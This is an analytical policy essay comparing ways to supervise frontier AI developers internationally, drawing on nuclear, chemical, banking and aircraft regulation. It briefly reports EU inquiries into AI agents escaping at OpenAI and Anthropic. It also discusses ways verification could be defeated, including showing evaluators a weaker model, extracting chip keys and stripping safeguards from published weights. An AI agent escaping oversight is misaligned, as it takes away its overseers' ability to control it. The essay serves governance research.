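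The convention also lets any member that suspects another of cheating demand a challenge inspection of any site in that state, declared or not. The accused state may not refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the most intrusive powers in any arms control treaty, but no state has ever used it.

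The power to request a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations just by existing. But governments have good reasons to avoid using it. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a suspected site, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a similar demand in return. When members doubted that Syria had declared its whole chemical programme after joining in 2013, they sent technical experts to question the government for years and never requested a challenge inspection. An AI agreement that relied on one government to accuse another could easily have the same problem. Routine or randomly chosen inspections would avoid it because they don't require an accusation.

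National law can also limit the inspections a treaty appears to allow. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. The United States could easily put the same limits on inspections of its AI laboratories.

### Supervising Europe's largest banks

Banking supervision in the euro area is the clearest example of direct supervision by a body above the state. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks itself, while national authorities supervise the rest under its oversight.

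The ECB directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion in assets. It also supervises some smaller banks, for instance because they are among the three largest in their country or do a lot of business across borders. In total it directly supervises about 115 banking groups, which hold more than four-fifths of the banking assets in the participating countries. National authorities supervise the other banks, around 2,000 smaller ones. An AI body that copied this division would supervise the few developers with the largest training runs and certify the regulators that supervised the rest.

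The ECB still needs those national authorities. A joint team watches each large bank, with ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. An ECB official leads the team and usually comes from a different country than the bank, which makes it harder for a government to protect a national favourite. The ECB can demand more capital, inspect offices and withdraw a bank's licence without the home government's permission.

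Evaluations have been fairly positive about the ECB's independence but less so about how it uses its powers. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, concluded in 2016 that the new system had made a good start but relied too heavily on national staff, especially for bank inspections. In 2023 it found that the ECB had not consistently demanded more capital from banks with higher credit risks. Bad loans at the large banks fell from more than 7 per cent of lending around 2015 to about 2 per cent a decade later, but economic recovery and government schemes to sell off those loans also contributed.

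*Supranational Supervision* (2022), by Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig, provides better evidence. It compares banks that lent to the same firm but had different supervisors. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against these loans than banks under national supervisors. National supervisors had also been more lenient with larger banks, and the ECB removed that bias. This supports the worry that a home state may be lenient with its most important firms. But the ECB lost some local information about risk, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that it did not supervise directly. If an international body supervised only the largest AI developers, dangerous work could similarly move to firms just below the threshold.

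The division of powers caused trouble in Latvia. In February 2018, the US Treasury accused ABLV, one of the country's largest banks, of systematic money laundering. The ECB supervised ABLV directly, but only for financial soundness, and the national authority remained responsible for checks on money laundering. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. After weak national supervision, the European Union created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which is due to begin directly supervising about 40 high-risk financial firms in 2028. Most firms will stay under national supervisors.

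### The European Commission and AI developers

The European Union now has the closest existing example of supranational supervision of AI developers. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office handles most of this enforcement, while national authorities remain responsible for many other AI products.

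The AI Office usually begins by asking for documents. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after its scientific panel raises an alert, according to the legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the European market.

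Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion. If a fifth of those sales were in Europe, losing that market could cost it $10 billion a year, so the power to withdraw a model is probably a more serious threat than a fine.

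Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people that cover certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model, but not the models themselves. The Commission must therefore rely mainly on documents and tests to examine models, and these may not reveal a model that a company has not declared.

The EU AI Office has a small staff. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the whole office at about 145 and cites an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150. Recruitment is slow because EU salaries compete poorly with those in industry. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači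 kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

These numbers look less hopeless per firm. If there are ten frontier developers, 40 people would mean four for each, and 150 would mean fifteen. The ECB has well over a thousand supervisory staff, or roughly ten for each large bank. But it can also draw on national supervisors with decades of experience, while few European countries have anyone who has examined a frontier model. A panel of 60 independent experts, described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, should help with difficult cases, but part-time advisers cannot replace staff who follow a developer every day.

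The AI Office acted quickly at first. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it could examine advanced models without relying only on developers' accounts.

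The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents of AI agents escaping there had been that summer and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A supervisor that depends on companies' reports can thus miss the same events as a certifier that depends on a national regulator's reports.

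By early December the Commission had still sent only requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The law may not fully cover the escapes, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission will have only weak powers over the stage at which these agents escaped, despite its strong powers over models on sale.

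*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to European leaders whose signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computation a developer used. That would bring the Commission closer to the inspectorates proposed for AI. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to judge the results, but it shows that a supervisor can have legal authority over a developer long before it can verify what the developer is doing.

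### What these cases have in common

| Regime | How supervisors get access | Strongest step they can take | Main weakness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | An agreement with the state | Report the state to the Security Council | Undeclared sites, and limited checks in weapon states |
| Chemical inspections | A treaty, with the national authority as escort | Refer the case to member states and the UN | No challenge inspection in almost 30 years |
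| Euro-area banking | EU law, directly binding on banks | Withdraw a bank's licence | Risky business can move to smaller banks |
| EU rules for AI models | EU law, directly binding on developers that sell in Europe | Fine a developer or withdraw its model from the EU market | Few staff, and doubtful reach before release |

The two European bodies can give orders to companies because EU countries share a legal system. EU regulations apply without a new national law, companies can challenge decisions before the EU's courts, and national authorities must help to enforce fines. The European Commission has inspected nuclear operators directly since the early years of the Euratom Treaty of 1957, and it can penalise them. The international nuclear and chemical bodies have no such legal system behind them, so they report to governments and wait for them to act. A worldwide AI agency would also start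 without one, whatever powers its treaty gave it.

Even the European Commission cannot rely on EU law alone, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Unlike a bank in Frankfurt, which cannot easily leave European jurisdiction, a developer in California can keep a model out of Europe and continue to use it at home. The Commission can bar a dangerous foreign model from the European market, but it generally cannot regulate how that model is developed abroad.

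Supervisors also need to be able to recognise a violation. The IAEA looks for missing nuclear material, the OPCW for listed chemicals, and the ECB for too little capital. AI has a partial equivalent in chips and training computation. Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that even this comparison fails, because nuclear programmes need rare materials and visible facilities while AI's ingredients are spread across the global economy. Belfield's point about the concentrated chip supply partly answers this, but it does not help with finished models. An article in War on the Rocks adds that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes at once, so finding it proves much less than finding an illegal enrichment plant would have under the Baruch Plan.

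All the working regimes rely on competent national authorities for records, escorts or staff. This is a reason to build domestic AI regulators even if the eventual aim is direct international supervision. Without an American licensing regime, an international inspectorate in the United States would have to collect for itself much of what the IAEA receives from national authorities.

Governments accepted supervision when they got something for it. Countries without nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance about their neighbours. In June 2012, during a debt crisis, euro-area leaders agreed to common bank supervision as a condition for letting the common rescue fund support banks directly. Spain was then seeking up to €100 billion for its banks. An AI body might offer China better access to advanced chips in return for inspections, if the United States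 allowed it. It is harder to think of a comparable offer for the United States, whose companies design most of those chips and whose developers are already ahead.

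## Which model better protects secrets and limits the spread of dangerous AI?

The United States has less to gain from inspections than most countries. It also has more to lose from leaks, because its developers hold many of the secrets an inspector could take. Dangerous AI can also spread through a country that regulates badly, for instance if its data centres are easy to rob or rent chips to anyone who pays. A regime can be good at preventing leaks through inspections but bad at preventing spread through poorly regulated countries, or the reverse.

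In the invented case, the developer works in country A but stores its model's weights on machines in country B. Under certification, no foreign official reads the developer's code. But if B's regulator never tests the data centre's security, a third country may steal the weights, and A's regulator can do little about it. Under firm-level monitoring, an international team might find the flaw in the data centre's security, but one of its members might tell his own government about it before anyone fixes it.

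### What a monitor could learn

Trager and colleagues expect secrets to leak in two ways. Staff may learn them on the job or by accident, and hackers or insiders may copy the data that the monitoring body stores.

| What escapes | How a monitor might come across it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Testing the model or inspecting the machines that hold it | Run the model without paying to train it |
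| Training methods | Reading code, settings and logs, or talking to staff | Train a comparable model with fewer chips |
| Training data | Checking what the developer trained on | Skip much of the work of collecting it |
| Security weaknesses | Auditing networks and access controls | Steal the rest later |
| Patterns of chip use | Collecting reports from data centres | Guess when the next model is due and how much computing power the country could mobilise |

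Weights are the quickest to use. A thief who stole a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would save about $210 million at the rental price assumed earlier. But weights are very large files, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its machines, and it has some chance of noticing a theft.

Someone who learns a training method can remember it and pass it on. Trager and colleagues give the example of a discovery that makes training ten times as efficient. A rival who learned it could do the same run for about $21 million and reuse the method for every later model. Methods are therefore probably the main worry with human inspectors, who would rarely need a copy of the weights but might well need to understand how the developer trained them.

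Informal contact makes it harder to control what evaluators learn. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), employees may tell evaluators who work on site more than they would put in a formal document, including concerns they haven't raised with management. Those conversations could be very useful for safety, but the company's lawyers cannot review them beforehand.

### Keeping the inspector at home

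Trager and colleagues expect an international inspectorate to leak secrets, so they leave the close examination of developers to each developer's home government. That government can vet its inspectors and prosecute any who leak, and it usually wants its own companies to stay ahead.

Some evidence supports giving sensitive checks to public officials. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive and the potential harm was high. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's internals. However, they did not measure whether public auditors leak less. They also compared public with private auditors within one jurisdiction, so their findings don't favour a national regulator over an international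 one.

Certification would still carry a smaller risk of leaks through the standards themselves. The IAIO could write better standards if it knew the leading algorithms, but that knowledge would make it a target for spies. Trager and colleagues think many standards don't require that knowledge, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorist attacks. But other standards may have to describe a specific way of misusing AI, or explain how users can add dangerous capabilities to a model after its release.

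For these cases, Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA handled national intelligence after the discovery of Iraq's secret sites. The agency made staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few people see the material, and punished breaches. Governments could also brief the director general in private. Allison Carnegie, who co-wrote the 2023 report, and Austin Carson argue that these precautions led states to share more. Alternatively, a state could recommend a standard without explaining its technical basis, though other countries would then have less reason to adopt it. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to help but not to solve the problem.

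### What inspectors have leaked before

Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. The cases from Iraq are more ambiguous. Milhollin's *Testimony* to Congress (1993) describes an Iraqi official who had been an IAEA inspector and had used that experience to help outwit the agency. He brought home knowledge of how inspections worked, which is useful for cheating but is different from knowledge of a foreign company's methods.

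Iraq also used the IAEA's public database of nuclear research to list documents it wanted, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information About Nuclear Weapons*. It avoided ordering them from the agency because "you might get asked questions", explained Khidhir Hamza, who had worked on the weapons programme. The database therefore helped Iraq, but the risk of attracting the agency's attention deterred it from ordering documents there.

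The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* argued that the IAEA's help with civilian nuclear technology could inadvertently assist a secret weapons programme. The same concern applies to Belfield's proposed agency, which would spread access to AI as well as monitor it, but is less relevant to a body that only inspects.

The IAEA also has rules to limit what its inspectors learn. The model safeguards agreement, quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), requires precautions to protect commercial and industrial secrets and keeps inspections to the minimum needed. The agency must propose each inspector to the state by name and wait up to 30 days for an answer. Milhollin complained that the agency was too secretive. American intelligence officials told it what they knew about Iraq, but its confidentiality rules kept them from learning what inspectors found with that information.

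The clearest case of spying through inspections involved the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM. The Security Council created it in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to help the IAEA with nuclear inspections. Davis and Kay's *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* explains that the teams planned inspections partly from national intelligence, which the IAEA had previously refused to use. The five nuclear-weapon states nominated the weapons experts. This made the inspections much more effective. In June 1991, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound. Iraq kept them out, but they photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying away equipment from the secret enrichment programme.

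But the same closeness to national governments gave the United States a chance to spy. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a *Washington Post* investigation from March 1999. UNSCOM had cameras in Iraqi installations and needed equipment to send the pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who installed this equipment in 1996 hid antennas in it that picked up conversations between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to the newspaper's official sources, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the information they collected had nothing to do with its mandate.

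The Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation that intercepted coded radio messages from Iraq's security services. Arms Control Today cites newspaper reports, based on sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, that information gained through UNSCOM helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, made a weaker claim. He alleged that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but CBS News noted that he did not prove all his claims.

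Iraq had obstructed the inspections from the start, so the scandal did not end them by itself. But the scandal did influence the design of the body that replaced UNSCOM, which followed a UN panel's recommendation to use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments.

An AI inspectorate would struggle to do the same. It would probably have to borrow engineers at first, many of them American, because so few people understand frontier training. It might also depend on one country's companies for its monitoring devices. China would have good reason to suspect both the engineers and the devices. The Iraqi case therefore supports keeping inspections domestic where rivals are involved, though it is evidence about borrowed staff and equipment more than about international organisations. It also concerned military targets in a defeated country, so it cannot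 show how often inspectors would steal from a company.

### Can domestic regulators keep secrets?

Hackers can break into national regulators too. In 2016 they got into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and traders used the stolen company results before they were published. An AI regulator that held details of every large training run would be a more attractive target, probably for foreign intelligence services.

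The number of regulators also affects the risk of a breach. Suppose ten national regulators each have a 3 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and these risks are independent. The chance that at least one is breached is then about 26 per cent. A single well-protected international body with a 10 per cent chance would be less likely to suffer a breach, although a breach there could expose every developer at once. Trager and colleagues would let countries with weak cybersecurity ask the IAIO to monitor their firms.

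This objection has less force for most countries, because their regulators would hold few frontier secrets. Frontier developers are mainly in the United States and China, whose governments have large security services. The objection applies more to countries like B, which have no leading developer but host the machines on which foreign developers train. Besides, an international inspectorate would rarely replace the national regulator, so both would hold sensitive information and a spy could target either.

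A more serious objection is that a country which shows no evidence gives its rivals no reason to believe it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes a description of evaluations limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". A regulator's summary has the same weakness when the reader is a hostile government. If the American regulator told China that every developer had passed, but kept all the evidence at home, China would have only the regulator's word for it.

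AI Frontiers, by contrast, argues that whole-lab inspection would change little for secrecy, because states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack the networks. This is probably partly true. The estimate cited earlier, that Chinese developers would be about seven months further behind if they could not follow American work closely, suggests that a lot of useful knowledge already crosses the border.

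But an inspector with permission to read all of a company's code can learn more than a spy who steals some of its secrets. A spy must avoid discovery and guess which files matter, while a resident inspector can ask an engineer to explain them. Companies could also improve their security over the next few years, unless an agreement required them to admit the rival's inspectors. AI Frontiers is more persuasive about a serious slowdown, in which new methods would matter less because neither side could use them freely.

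### Why more assurance exposes more information

Arms control negotiators have struggled with this trade-off for decades. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that the openness a state needs to prove compliance may reveal weaknesses its rival can exploit. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology which improves monitoring may also improve espionage, which would make agreement harder.

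In War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, illustrates this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two sides did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that required inspections.

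Daley argues that AI would make it easier to extract secrets from the information that inspections produce. Even routine compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine these with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements. It can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the inspected country cannot know how much it is giving away.

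He describes the result as a loop. A country fears what others will infer from its data, so it restricts access. The other side is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access. Meanwhile, domestic opponents of the agreement cite every remaining doubt as proof that it can't be verified. Meeting their demands requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

This argument rests on the history of arms control, and there is no AI agreement yet to test it on. It also assumes that Washington and Beijing both want some monitoring. Still, it seems right about rivals, and it would also apply to certification. Other members who doubted A's regulator would ask for its files, and might later ask to accompany its inspectors. Certification initially exposes less than firm-level monitoring, but it also provides less assurance. If members keep asking for more proof, the difference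 between the two models shrinks.

### Checking compliance without seeing everything

Researchers have proposed several ways to ease this trade-off. The most practical today is to test the model on the developer's own premises, so the weights never leave. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) favors on-site testing for security because the developer keeps control of access to its weights and training data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes further precautions. Evaluators would see only what their task requires and work on company computers. Lawyers would review their notes or hold them in escrow, and evaluators would have to wait before joining a competitor.

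Companies could adopt all these measures in 2026 without new technology, but they would work best against ordinary commercial leaks. A waiting period does little to stop an inspector who reports to an intelligence service, because he can pass on what he knows without changing jobs. A confidentiality agreement is also hard to enforce once he returns home. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* accordingly expects governments to resist foreign evaluators and suggests voluntary visits in the meantime.

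On-site testing also requires the inspector to trust the developer, which might present a weaker model than the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that outside evaluations currently rely almost entirely on trust that developers are not trying to deceive anyone. A low-tech alternative would be a secure data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors could test the model more freely. However, the developer would have to copy its weights there, and that copy would also need protection.

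#### Limiting the questions

Inspectors could instead agree beforehand to ask only certain questions, such as whether a training run stayed under 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Software would examine the records and return only yes or no. The chemical inspectors' restricted instruments work the same way.

Inspectors could learn almost exactly how large a training run was from yes-or-no answers alone, if they could ask whether it exceeded a different figure each time. Each answer could halve the range of possible sizes, so ten answers could narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. The agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as their wording.

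Legal limits on questions are an established practice, but the software is less mature. War on the Rocks reports that researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Those tasks are far from a whole monitoring regime. Such software could run in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the two sides would still have to specify which code may run there and what evaluators may learn from it, which would be complicated if evaluators adapt their tests as they go.

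#### Letting the hardware answer

The most ambitious idea is hardware that confirms how a developer used its chips without revealing the model. A meter on each chip could count operations and sign the total with a secret key, so that any tampering with the total could be detected. The inspector would learn how much computation the chips performed but nothing about the training method.

A total does not show what the chips computed, but proof-of-training would provide some evidence of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives the inspector a short digital fingerprint of each one. If the developer later changed a copy, its fingerprint would no longer match. The inspector then picks some intervals at random, and a trusted computer repeats the training for each. If the results match the saved copies, the developer probably described those parts of the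 run truthfully.

If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 of them at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false interval. If it has falsified only 1 per cent, the inspector must check about 300 for the same chance. Each check needs the training code and data for that interval, so catching the smaller violation means exposing five times as much to whoever controls the trusted computer. A secure enclave could in principle run the checks and reveal only the result.

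These tools are not ready. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed the mechanisms international verification most needs, including on-chip metering, proof-of-training and hardware off-switches, as still in research and development. The mechanisms closer to use mostly help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. According to AI Frontiers, a government could attack such mechanisms by extracting secret keys from chips or flipping bits with a laser.

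Recording a data centre's traffic may be easier than redesigning chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes using these recordings as raw evidence of what the chips did, but somebody would still have to work out whether the developer complied. Alternatives include small chips that monitor memory traffic and tamper-proof cases for the processors.

If these tools mature, they will help firm-level monitoring most, because they address its main weakness. They would also help certification, since a national regulator could send rival countries a signed result instead of asking them to trust its word. Until then, monitoring depends mainly on people on site, and when countries are rivals, domestic inspectors pose less risk of leaking secrets.

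### How each model would limit the spread

Under certification, the data-centre licence would keep unlicensed developers from using large clusters, and the export rule would keep chips out of uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues would apply the export rule to models too, so a developer could not sell its weights to a buyer there.

These rules work well on companies that want to stay in business, but they do little to stop thieves. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but a thief can send stolen weights over the internet or carry them on an ordinary storage drive. Preventing theft therefore depends heavily on security in the certified countries. A regulator may have an excellent cybersecurity rule but never test it, and the IAIO might discover this only at the next assessment, after the weights have been stolen.

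Direct tracking would depend less on each national regulator. This is an advantage in countries such as B, where the security of a foreign developer's most valuable files may depend on an inexperienced regulator. An international body with its own register could notice when chips disappeared from a member's data centres, and could inspect the security of those that remained. If a developer split one training run among five countries, it might look like a medium-sized customer to each regulator, but the international body could combine the countries' records to see the whole run.

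The chip register itself would not protect the model weights, because somebody could copy them without moving a single chip. Direct monitoring reduces theft only if inspectors also test the data centre's defences, and a report on weak defences is one of the most dangerous documents they could leak.

Tracking also covers only the chips that an agreement names. *How to Catch a GPU* analyses specialised AI chips and leaves ordinary processors and the graphics chips in home computers to further research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that if developers learned to train dangerous models on thousands of scattered consumer devices, this would undermine the layers of verification that focus on AI chips. Some AI models also now perform better when they use more computation on each answer, so a country could gain capability without a new training run for either governance model to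 detect.

### Once the weights are public

Both governance models lose most of their power when a developer publishes an AI system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can then download and copy the weights, and no authority can recall the copies. Publishing them can be legal. In July 2025, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, about a trillion numbers in all.

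A model with about one trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes if users compress each parameter to four bits. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one server can run it. Eight chips is far below the 1,000 at which Trager and colleagues would license a data centre, and below the 16 at which Scher and colleagues would register a cluster. A country without a certificate could therefore run the model on a machine it already owns.

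Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. While a company keeps its model on its own servers, a regulator can require the company to refuse dangerous requests, close a customer's account or correct a fault. Anyone with the weights can avoid these controls and train the safeguards away, usually for a small fraction of what the model cost to train. Stolen weights have the same effect if the thief publishes them, though a government that steals a model may prefer to keep it to itself.

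Under either model, regulators would therefore have to act before an AI system is released. Under certification, the common standard could require domestic regulators to test a system and forbid its publication if it is too dangerous. An international licensing body could impose the same condition itself. Both approaches would need countries to agree on what is too dangerous to publish, and a single country that is home to a major developer could defeat the rule by not joining. Trager and colleagues see some basis for agreement, because the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in keeping smaller groups from threatening them with openly released models.

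After a model is released, chip controls can still limit the scale of its use. A small group with one server could ask the model for help with a weapon, and neither regime would be likely to detect it. Using the model to run millions of automated cyberattacks at once would take far more chips, which a compute provider might report or an inspector might find.

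## Which model responds faster to a violation?

Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a regulator that acts a month late may achieve nothing. Because AI develops so quickly, Trager and colleagues prefer enforcement by domestic regulators to referral to the UN Security Council. But a regulator can act quickly only against a violation it knows about and wants to stop.

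### The four stages of a response

Responding to a violation takes four stages. Somebody notices that something may be wrong (detection), then establishes what happened and whether it broke a rule (confirmation). Somebody with authority chooses what to do (decision), and the order takes effect, for instance when a data centre cuts off a customer (remedy). People remain exposed to the danger until all four are complete, so if detection takes 12 weeks, shortening the decision from a week to a day makes very little difference.

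Who acts at each stage under certification depends on whether a developer or a country has broken the rules.

| Stage | Certification: a developer breaks a rule | Certification: a country stops enforcing its rules | Firm-level monitoring: a developer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The domestic regulator, often from a data centre's report | The certifying body, at an assessment or from compute data | The international body's staff |
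| Confirmation | The domestic regulator, which can demand records | The certifying body's assessors, whose findings the country can contest | International inspectors, if the state admits them |
| Decision | The domestic regulator or a court | The certifying body's board | The international body if it can suspend licences, otherwise governments |
| Remedy | The developer or data centre obeys a domestic order | Other members restrict trade until the country repairs its regulator | The host state enforces the body's order |

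In the hypothetical case, the developer in country A declares half the true size of its training run. If A's regulator is working properly, it compares the declaration with the data centre's report, asks the developer to explain, and orders it to stop. B's regulator passes the order to the data centre. All this could happen within days, without the IAIO's involvement.

The response is much slower if nobody in A reads the report. Suppose the IAIO assesses each country every five years, and A's regulator is equally likely to stop working at any time between assessments. The next assessors would arrive two and a half years later, on average. The FATF takes at least 27 weeks from a country visit to a plenary discussion, and usually gives the country about a year to improve before it considers a public listing. If the IAIO moved at that pace, other members would start restricting trade with A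 about four years after its regulator stopped working. A developer could complete sixteen consecutive 90-day training runs in that time.

The IAIO could shorten this delay. Regular data from compute providers, which Trager added to the design in 2026, might reveal the problem between assessments. The IAIO could also flag a serious problem separately from a country's overall score, as ICAO's auditors can by raising a "significant safety concern", and provisionally suspend the country's certificate. But a suspension would hurt every developer in the country, so the board would want good evidence first, and collecting it would probably take at least weeks.

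Monitoring firms directly avoids the long wait for an assessment. But if B refuses to enforce the body's order, the response becomes a diplomatic dispute, as it does under the certification model.

### Why a domestic regulator could be quicker

A domestic regulator has legal power over the firms in its country. It can order a developer to stop, fine it, or ask a court for an emergency order that the police will enforce. An international body usually needs a national authority to carry out its orders. Even where the IAIO monitored firms at a country's request, Trager and colleagues would leave penalties to the home state, so the IAIO would have to pass each finding to a national authority before anyone could act on it. They add that such a country should count as fully compliant only if the IAIO's monitoring is credibly connected to the country's own enforcement, so that failures are dealt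 with in time.

Being nearby also helps the regulator respond quickly. Its staff can visit a developer the same afternoon, and they know whom to phone and what the firm's normal work looks like. An international team may need visas, an escort and a briefing first.

A domestic regulator also does not need a diplomatic vote. One official can often sign the order, whereas an international board may include allies of the developer's home state. However, this advantage comes from the regulator's legal authority, not from being domestic. An international AI body that could withdraw licences itself, as the European Central Bank can for banks, would not need a vote among states either.

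The main reply is that a regulator able to act fast may not want to, just as Europe's national supervisors have been reluctant to act against their larger banks. The developer may be one of the country's most valuable companies, and ministers may want it to stay ahead of a foreign rival. If the regulator approved the model in the first place, stopping it would mean admitting a mistake. A reluctant regulator can also stall without openly refusing to act, by asking for more data or extending a deadline, and outsiders will find this hard to tell from ordinary caution.

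### Speed against willingness

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a violation has just come to light. The home regulator has a 60% chance of stopping it after 7 days, and otherwise does nothing for a year. An international body needs 42 days to send inspectors and get approval, but it has a 90% chance of acting. Otherwise, the violation also lasts a year.

| | Home regulator | International body |
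|---|---|---|
| Expected days of exposure | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 365 = 150 | 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 365 = 74 |
| Chance of acting within 30 days | 60% | 0% |
| Chance of acting within 90 days | 60% | 90% |

The international body takes six times as long to act as the home regulator but leaves about half as much expected exposure. Of the home regulator's 150 days of expected exposure, 146 come from the cases in which it does nothing for a year. If it acted in one day instead of seven in the other cases, the average would fall by less than four days.

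If the home regulator acts with probability p, its expected exposure is 7p + 365(1 − p) days. This is below the international body's 74 days only if p exceeds about 0.81, which means the home regulator must promptly stop more than four in five violations.

However, averages can mislead when harm comes quickly. If a developer is going to publish dangerous weights within 30 days, the home regulator has a 60 per cent chance of preventing it and the international body has none. If the danger comes from finishing a 90-day training run that has just begun, the international body is the better choice.

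The 0.9 chance that the international body acts may also be too high. Such a body can fail because a state refuses entry or its board can't agree. If its chance of acting fell below about 0.67, it would leave more expected exposure than the home regulator does in this example. Nobody has the data to estimate these probabilities for AI, so the example only shows what the answer depends on. Older cases from other industries give some idea of how regulators and international bodies behave under pressure.

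### The Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, and the European Union and several other authorities did so on 12 March. That day the FAA, the regulator in Boeing's home country, said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

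The FAA had more power over Boeing and better access to its engineers than any foreign regulator, yet it acted later. Foreign regulators stopped flights because the two crashes looked alike, while the FAA wanted firmer evidence. That may have been ordinary engineering caution, but it may also have reflected the agency's closeness to Boeing. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight of the company had been grossly insufficient.

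However, the home regulator, the FAA, grounded the model only two days after China did. No regulator had grounded it after the first crash, when the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to handle the fault. In December 2018, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The American grounding came 135 days after the first crash, and foreign regulators were hardly any faster.

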